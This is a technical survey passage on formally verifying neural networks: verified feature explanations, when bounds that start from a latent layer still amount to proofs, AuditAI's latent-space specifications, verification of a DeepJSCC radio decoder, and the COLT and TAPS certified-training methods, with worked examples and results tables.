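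The basic algorithm goes through the features one at a time. It lets each feature vary together with those already freed and runs a complete verifier. The feature stays free if the verifier proves robustness and becomes part of the explanation if the verifier finds a counterexample. Timeouts are a problem because the algorithm then adds the feature to the explanation without knowing whether it matters.

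*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) divides the features into three groups. Invariants are features that the verifier has proved can vary together. Counterfactuals are features that led it to a misclassified input when they were allowed to vary. Unknowns are features for which it timed out, and they can still vary in later searches. Letting them vary makes counterexamples easier to find, so many searches end before they time out. The proof still covers the invariants, provided that all the counterfactuals and unknowns stay fixed.

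On a small breast cancer classifier with nine features, the standard algorithm finds a counterexample for feature 6, times out on features 7 and 9, and proves the other six invariant. It returns 6, 7 and 9 as the explanation without marking 7 and 9 as uncertain. In the new version, feature 7 stays free after its timeout, and the verifier then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9. The explanation grows to four features, but it separates 6, 8 and 9, which are known to matter in combination, from 7, whose status is still unknown.

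De Palma and colleagues call their algorithm FaVeX. It saves time in three ways:

- It tests features in large batches and halves any batch that fails. Once a single feature fails, it switches to testing the rest one by one.
- It reuses the case splits from one branch-and-bound search as the starting point for the next.
- It looks for a new counterexample near the most damaging input from the previous search, changing only the newly released feature.

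On a traffic-sign classifier with 100 ReLUs, these changes reduced the average time for a standard robust explanation from 477 to 30 seconds. The following table shows FaVeX's results on larger networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. CNN-3 has about 25,000 ReLUs and CNN-7 about 230,000.

| Network and radius | Standard: counterfactuals, unknowns | Time | New definition: counterfactuals, unknowns | Time |
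|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST, 0.25 | 0, 248 | 45 min | 160, 94 | 10 min |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0, 461 | 2.5 h | 210, 252 | 19 min |
| CNN-7, MNIST, 0.25 | 0, 452 | 4.0 h | 207, 249 | 1.2 h |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0, 731 | 7.1 h | 467, 266 | 1.8 h |

All figures are averages per image, over ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7. The new definition made the explanations less than 3% larger but yielded hundreds of counterfactuals where the standard one yielded none. The explanations are still large. For CNN-7 on MNIST, about 457 of the 784 pixels have to stay fixed.

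These networks were also trained to be certifiable, which makes them easier to verify. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the networks are small compared with those in many real applications. VGG-16 has about 59 times as many ReLUs as CNN-7 and was not trained to be certifiable. Grouping its input pixels into 144 cells, as EVA does, would greatly reduce the number of queries but would not make each query much easier.

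Other methods reduce the work by using bounds or smaller networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first looks for a provably sufficient explanation on an abstract network with fewer neurons, then refines that network in steps. Most of the explanation can come from a network a small fraction of the original's size. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use linear bounds to discard irrelevant features while gradually shrinking the set of allowed perturbations, so the result does not depend on the order in which features are tested. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+, an earlier verified method, on medium-sized to large networks. They also use attacks to estimate how far an explanation could be from a minimal one.

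When a method tests features in sequence, their order can greatly affect the size of the explanation. On the traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, De Palma and colleagues found that explanations averaged 852 features with the order from an early method, VeriX, and 287 with an order based on linear bounds on the margin. A ranking from the sampled hybrid could supply the order on networks too large for such bounds. A poor ranking would make the explanation larger, but the verifier would still have to prove that each feature could be released.

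## When are bounds that start in a latent space still a proof?

A proof that starts at a latent layer carries back to the input only if the latent set contains every activation that the perturbed inputs can produce. Write the network as $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h$ is the part before the latent layer and $g$ the part after it, and let $Z$ be the latent set from which the bounds start. The condition is

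$$h(x) \in Z \qquad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal X(x_0).$$

If the bounds prove a property of $g(z)$ for every $z$ in $Z$, then $f(x)$ has that property for every input $x$ in the perturbation set, because $f(x) = g(h(x))$ and, by the condition, $h(x)$ is in $Z$. If the activations of some perturbed input fall outside $Z$, the bounds prove nothing about that input.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, built an early certified training method on this condition. The method encloses all the activations that a bounded perturbation can reach in a convex outer set and minimises the worst-case loss over that set. As a detector, it catches every adversarial example within the norm bound but may also flag harmless images, because the outer set contains points that no input reaches.

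### What a sound latent box costs

Interval bound propagation (IBP) meets the condition at every layer. In the small network with $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, it gives the latent box $[-2, 2]^2$, which contains every reachable pair. A box from random samples, such as $[-1.92, 1.92]^2$, leaves out $(2, 0)$, which the input $(1, 1)$ produces. EVA's sampled ranges also leave out reachable values.

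Even a sound box can lose a proof, because it discards the way the latent activations depend on each other. Backward linear bounds on $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$ reach the latent layer as

$$\frac{y_1 + y_2}{2} + 2.$$

If the substitution continues to the input, the expression becomes $x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3. If it stops at the latent box, both activations can equal 2 at once and the bound rises to 4. The correct class has a fixed score of 3.5, so stopping early loses the certificate. Replacing the box with the diamond $|y_1| + |y_2| \le 2$ would keep it. The diamond contains every reachable pair, and the expression is again at most 3 over it.

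An outer set can also contain counterexamples that no allowed input produces. The latent point $(2, 2)$ gives the rival a score of 4, but no input in the square maps to it. A verifier that finds a violation in $Z$ must therefore find an allowed input that produces it before refuting the property.

### Latent sets as specifications

Containment is unnecessary when the claim is about the latent codes themselves, the short lists of numbers from which a generative model produces images. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents AuditAI, which checks classifiers before deployment and uses such claims to describe changes that pixel balls describe badly. Turning a face by five degrees alters many pixels greatly, so a ball large enough to include the turned face would also include many unrelated images. A generative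 model may represent the same turn as a small change in a few of the numbers in the latent code.

AuditAI expresses each requirement as a unit test. For example, a classifier that detects eyeglasses must give the same answer while the face turns by less than 30 degrees. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reject propagating the range of angles through the generator to get pixel bounds and then through the classifier, because the box around the generated images would be far larger than the set of images itself.

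The classifier and the generative model instead share an encoder $e$, so the classifier becomes $f(x) = f_d(e(x))$, where the head $f_d$ has five fully connected layers. For an image with code $z_0 = e(x)$, the verifier lets the chosen entries of the code vary by up to $\epsilon$ and bounds the output of $f_d$. It doesn't propagate bounds through the encoder or the generator, so the size of those networks doesn't affect how much computation the proof takes. Certified training of the head uses CROWN-IBP from the auto_LiRPA library.

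Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested AuditAI with generators for chest X-rays, faces and photographs of towers, among others. The next table gives verified error, with a separate classifier trained for each $\epsilon$. The task is to detect eyeglasses on the faces and vegetation in the tower photographs.

| Unit test | $\epsilon = 0.5$ | $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon = 1.5$ | $\epsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
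| Pneumonia, chest X-rays | 2% | 12% | 24% | 43% |
| Pose, faces | 1% | 20% | 37% | 48% |
| Expression, faces | 1% | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| Clouds, towers | 2% | 14% | 32% | 44% |
| Brightness, towers | 1% | 18% | 35% | 49% |

The values of $\epsilon$ are in units of the latent code, so a user cannot tell from the table how many degrees a face may turn. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a differently scaled code, verified error rose from 20% at $\epsilon = 0.005$ to 51% at 0.01 and 89% at 0.02.

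For comparison, Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier with CROWN-IBP on pixel perturbations. At a verified error of 50%, its certified pixel ball corresponded to a change of 0.14% in the latent code, while AuditAI certified a change of 12%. But measured as $\ell_2$ distance in pixels, AuditAI's range was only 17% larger, and 20% larger at a verified error of 88%. The paper's introduction gives 25% at a verified *accuracy* of 88%, apparently by mistake. Comparing distances alone also overstates AuditAI's advantage, because a pixel ball contains changes in every direction, while the latent range contains only those the generator can make.

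### Which images does the latent proof cover?

AuditAI's theorem guarantees the head's output for every code in the range, so it covers any image that the encoder maps into that range. It covers generated images of turned faces only if the encoder maps them back into the range. Suppose the certified range for one entry of the code is $[-1, 1]$, and the generator draws a face using the value 0.9. If the encoder assigns that face a value of 1.2, the head receives a code outside the certified range.

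The guarantee about face angle covers, at most, pictures that the generator can produce. A real photograph of the same person at the same angle may contain an earring or a shadow that the generator cannot produce, and its code may lie outside the range covered by the proof. Small pixel changes can also move the code out of that range, because the proof does not constrain the encoder.

The generator can also fail by changing the true class along with the angle or the lighting. Bharadhwaj and colleagues checked this for pneumonia by giving 1,000 generated X-rays per setting to an independent classifier, whose accuracy fell from 85% at $\epsilon = 0.5$ to 75% at $\epsilon = 2$. Human participants could not reliably distinguish generated X-rays from real ones up to $\epsilon = 1$, but at $\epsilon = 4$ and above they identified more than 70% correctly. The authors therefore recommend leaving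 the largest ranges out of the specification.

Another experiment varied the brightness of real photographs. Of 1,000 images certified in the latent space, CROWN-IBP failed to certify 96 in pixel space at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 85 at $\epsilon = 1.5$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report these as images that could be attacked, but the bound can fail even when no attack exists, so the figures are upper limits on the number of vulnerable images.

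AuditAI's deployment rule is less reliable than its proofs because it can accept images that no certificate covers. The rule merges the certified ranges of all training images into one global range by averaging their limits and widening the result by a standard deviation. A user then encodes a new image and checks whether the relevant entry of its code falls inside. Suppose two training codes are 0 and 10, each certified within a distance of 1. The lower limits average 4 and the upper limits average 6, both with a standard deviation of 5, so the global range is $[-1, 11]$. A new code of 5 passes the check although neither certificate covers it. Bounding the head around the new image's own code would be safer, and it takes little computation because the head has only five layers.

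### Image transmission over a noisy channel

In wireless image transmission, the disturbance acts directly on a latent code. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies DeepJSCC, in which one network encodes a picture as $k$ complex numbers, a radio sends these symbols, and a second network decodes what arrives. The verifier bounds only the decoder, over intervals around the transmitted symbols, and returns an upper limit on the mean absolute pixel error. Ordinary bound propagation can handle this error because $|r| = \mathrm{ReLU}(r) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-r)$, where $r$ is the error in a single pixel value.

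The models are small, reconstructing CIFAR-10 pictures from 32, 192 or 256 symbols with 7,700, 29,100 and 143,400 parameters. Le and colleagues replaced one type of decoder layer with an equivalent that their verifier could handle and retrained the models, which lowered picture quality by at most 0.35 decibels. They kept the decoder's parametric ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a learned slope $a$ where an ordinary ReLU would return 0. For $0 \le a \le 1$, any line through the origin with a slope between $a$ and 1 is a valid lower bound on the parametric ReLU.

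Noise in the radio channel changes the real and imaginary parts of each symbol separately. An error in the receiver's channel estimate rotates all the symbols by the same unknown angle $\theta$, which is at most $\delta$. To include this rotation, a separate interval for each symbol has to grow by $2\sin(\delta/2)$ times the symbol's size, or about 17% at $\delta = 10°$. If two transmitted symbols are both equal to 1, the rotation keeps them equal, but the separate intervals allow their imaginary parts to differ by up to 0.35.

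Le and colleagues avoid this loss by adding a linear layer in front of the decoder that multiplies every symbol by the same complex number $h$. The verifier then needs an interval only for the two parts of $h$,

$$\mathrm{Re}(h) \in [\cos\delta, 1], \qquad \mathrm{Im}(h) \in [-\sin\delta, \sin\delta],$$

plus the intervals for the noise. The small box contains every allowed rotation, so containment holds, and the linear bounds keep track of the angle that all the symbols share. For the small model at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the certified error at $\delta = 10°$ fell from about 0.52 to 0.33, almost the same as with no rotation. For the largest model, the median over all settings fell from 0.46 to 0.27.

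The largest model also needed special training. After ordinary training, its certified error under noise alone stayed above 1 at every noise level, and a bound that large is useless because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Le and colleagues then penalised the decoder's Lipschitz constant, reducing it from 215.6 to 25.5. The certified error fell to 0.85 at 10 decibels and 0.08 at 30, but picture quality dropped by 2.01 decibels.

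The test at $\delta = 10°$ checked whether the error stayed below each of seven thresholds between 0.25 and 0.40 for ten pictures at five noise levels, giving 350 queries. With the Lipschitz penalty and the shared rotation, 192 queries were certified safe, compared with 19 with separate intervals. Without the penalty, none were certified. DeepPoly took about 0.1 seconds per query and proved as many as α-CROWN, while IBP proved none. These requirements are loose, because a uniformly mid-grey picture never has a mean error above 0.5.

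The proof applies to a real radio transmission only if every received symbol stays inside its interval. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so some symbols will fall outside. Le and colleagues use an interval of three standard deviations as an example, which contains 99.7% of the noise on each axis. But the largest model has 512 axes, and if the noise is independent across them, it stays inside the interval on every axis in only about 25% of transmissions. Raising that share to 99.7% would take intervals of about 4.55 standard deviations. When a symbol falls outside its interval, the certificate no longer applies, though the picture may still be good.

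A test with two radios shows the same dependence on measurement. Le and colleagues sent 300 probe signals, set $\delta$ to the 99th percentile of the measured phase errors (5.4°), and then transmitted ten pictures 30 times each. The worst error was 0.082, below the certified 0.128 for that picture. This supports the channel model. But the range of angles came from samples and left out the largest 1% of the measured errors, so applying the decoder's proven bound to this radio link gives an estimate rather than a proof. The proof also assumes a fixed transmitted picture, so it does not cover an attacker who alters the picture before encoding.

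### Attacks inside a sound latent set

Some training methods compute a sound latent set and then deliberately give up soundness in the layers after it. COLT, introduced in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020), encloses the activations at a chosen layer in a convex set, searches that set for points that make the rest of the network fail, and trains the later layers on those points. The latent sets are zonotopes, shapes that keep some of the dependence between neurons, like the diamond in the small example.

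At first, COLT's attack covers the whole network, as in ordinary adversarial training. The cut then advances layer by layer, and training updates only the weights after it. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that a four-layer network takes almost two days to train this way. Because the early layers are never trained to keep their own bounds tight, certification needs an exact solver, and certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days, according to the code's documentation. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* reports 78.4% standard and 60.5% verified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent method.

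Mao and colleagues' own method, TAPS, trains both parts together. It uses IBP up to the cut and then runs a separate PGD attack inside the latent box for each rival class. The leads that these attacks find go into the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{TAPS}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} \exp\bigl(\max_{z \in Z}\,[g_i(z) - g_y(z)]\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where PGD only approximates the maximum. To train the early layers, the method also has to know how the attacked point would move if the box changed. PGD has no useful derivative for this, so TAPS supplies an artificial one. For the lower limit of each latent activation, it is 1 if the attacked point sits at that limit and falls linearly to 0 at the middle of the interval. The upper limit works the same way in reverse.

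The resulting loss can be too high or too low. In the small example, a perfect attack in the box $[-2, 2]^2$ finds a rival score of 4, twice the true maximum. An attack that starts where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both negative has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't move and returns 0. TAPS reverses the order of EVA's hybrid by running an unsound search after computing a sound latent set, but its errors also partly cancel. On a small MNIST network, the average error of TAPS's loss estimate was about a fifth of SABR's, which was about a sixth of IBP's.

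As with SABR, the unsound training loss does not affect the final certificate. MN-BaB, a complete branch-and-bound verifier, checks the trained network over the full pixel ball without using that loss.

The training loss affects how many images the verifier can certify. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, a network trained on the TAPS loss alone had 94.5% accuracy under attack, but MN-BaB certified only 17.5% of the images it tested and took 817 seconds per image on average. Multiplying the TAPS loss by the ordinary IBP loss, with suitable weights on their gradients, raised verified accuracy to 93.62% and cut the average time to 6.9 seconds. The strength of the attack used in training mattered much less, since a single PGD step still gave 93.36% verified accuracy.

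### Where to place the cut

Moving TAPS's cut towards the input leaves more layers to the attack and fewer to IBP, so training does less to keep the bounds tight. With no ReLU layers after the cut, TAPS is the same as IBP training. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, placing all six ReLU layers after the cut instead of one raised standard accuracy from 97.94% to 98.88% but lowered verified accuracy from 93.62% to 92.70%.

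On CIFAR-10, the best position for the cut depends on the radius. At 2/255, standard accuracy kept rising as more layers came after the cut, and verified accuracy also rose until the attacked part was quite large. Only MN-BaB could prove the extra robustness. IBP and CROWN-IBP soon proved less, because the networks no longer suited their looser bounds. At 8/255, verified accuracy was highest with a single ReLU layer after the cut. With more, all the accuracies dropped suddenly and then partly recovered. Mao and colleagues hypothesize that the IBP part of the loss begins to dominate there and that training becomes harder.

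The designs compare as follows. The costs come from different tasks and machines, so they indicate only the scale.

| Design | Source of the latent set | Property proved | Inputs covered | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA's hybrid | random samples | none | none | about 65 s per explanation |
| AuditAI, Bharadhwaj and colleagues | chosen range around a code | correct class | images whose codes lie in the range | 7 to 8 hours of training |
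| DeepJSCC, Le and colleagues | model of the radio channel | limit on mean pixel error | received symbols in the range, for one picture | about 0.1 s per query |
| COLT, Balunovic and Vechev | sound zonotope, in training only | correct class, by exact solver | the whole pixel ball | up to several days for 10,000 images |
| TAPS, Mao and colleagues | IBP box, in training only | correct class, by MN-BaB | the whole pixel ball | 6.9 s per image on MNIST |

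### A certified head on a pretrained encoder

AuditAI's ImageNet experiment puts a small certified head on a large pretrained encoder. The encoder runs once per image in the ordinary way and the bounds cover only the head, so in principle the encoder could have billions of parameters without making the proof any harder. Training the head for 100 passes took about eight hours on one GPU.

A proof that starts in a latent space gives no pixel radius by itself. An attacker can change the pixels so that the encoder returns a code typical of another class. The head may be robust around the original code, but it now receives a different code and assigns it to the other class, as it should.

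A limit on the encoder would close the gap. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the $\ell_2$ norm and the head is certified within a distance $\rho$ of the image's code, every pixel perturbation smaller than

$$\frac{\rho}{L}$$

keeps the code inside the certified ball. This is the containment condition again, with a ball in place of a box. But ordinary training does not keep $L$ small. If $\rho = 0.5$ and the best provable value of $L$ is 1,000, the certified pixel radius is 0.0005, less than a seventh of one colour step even if the whole change goes into a single value. Propagating IBP through the encoder would also be sound, but in a deep encoder without certified training its box would be far too wide for the head to tolerate.

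Randomized smoothing can certify the encoder and head together without bounding either, but it requires thousands of passes through the large encoder, which cancels the reduction in computation that made a small head attractive.

For some disturbances, such as rounding the latent codes, a certificate for the head is enough. If a system stores its codes rounded to steps of size $s$, each number is off by at most $s/2$. A latent box of that radius contains every possible rounding error, so a proof over the box guarantees that rounding cannot change the prediction.
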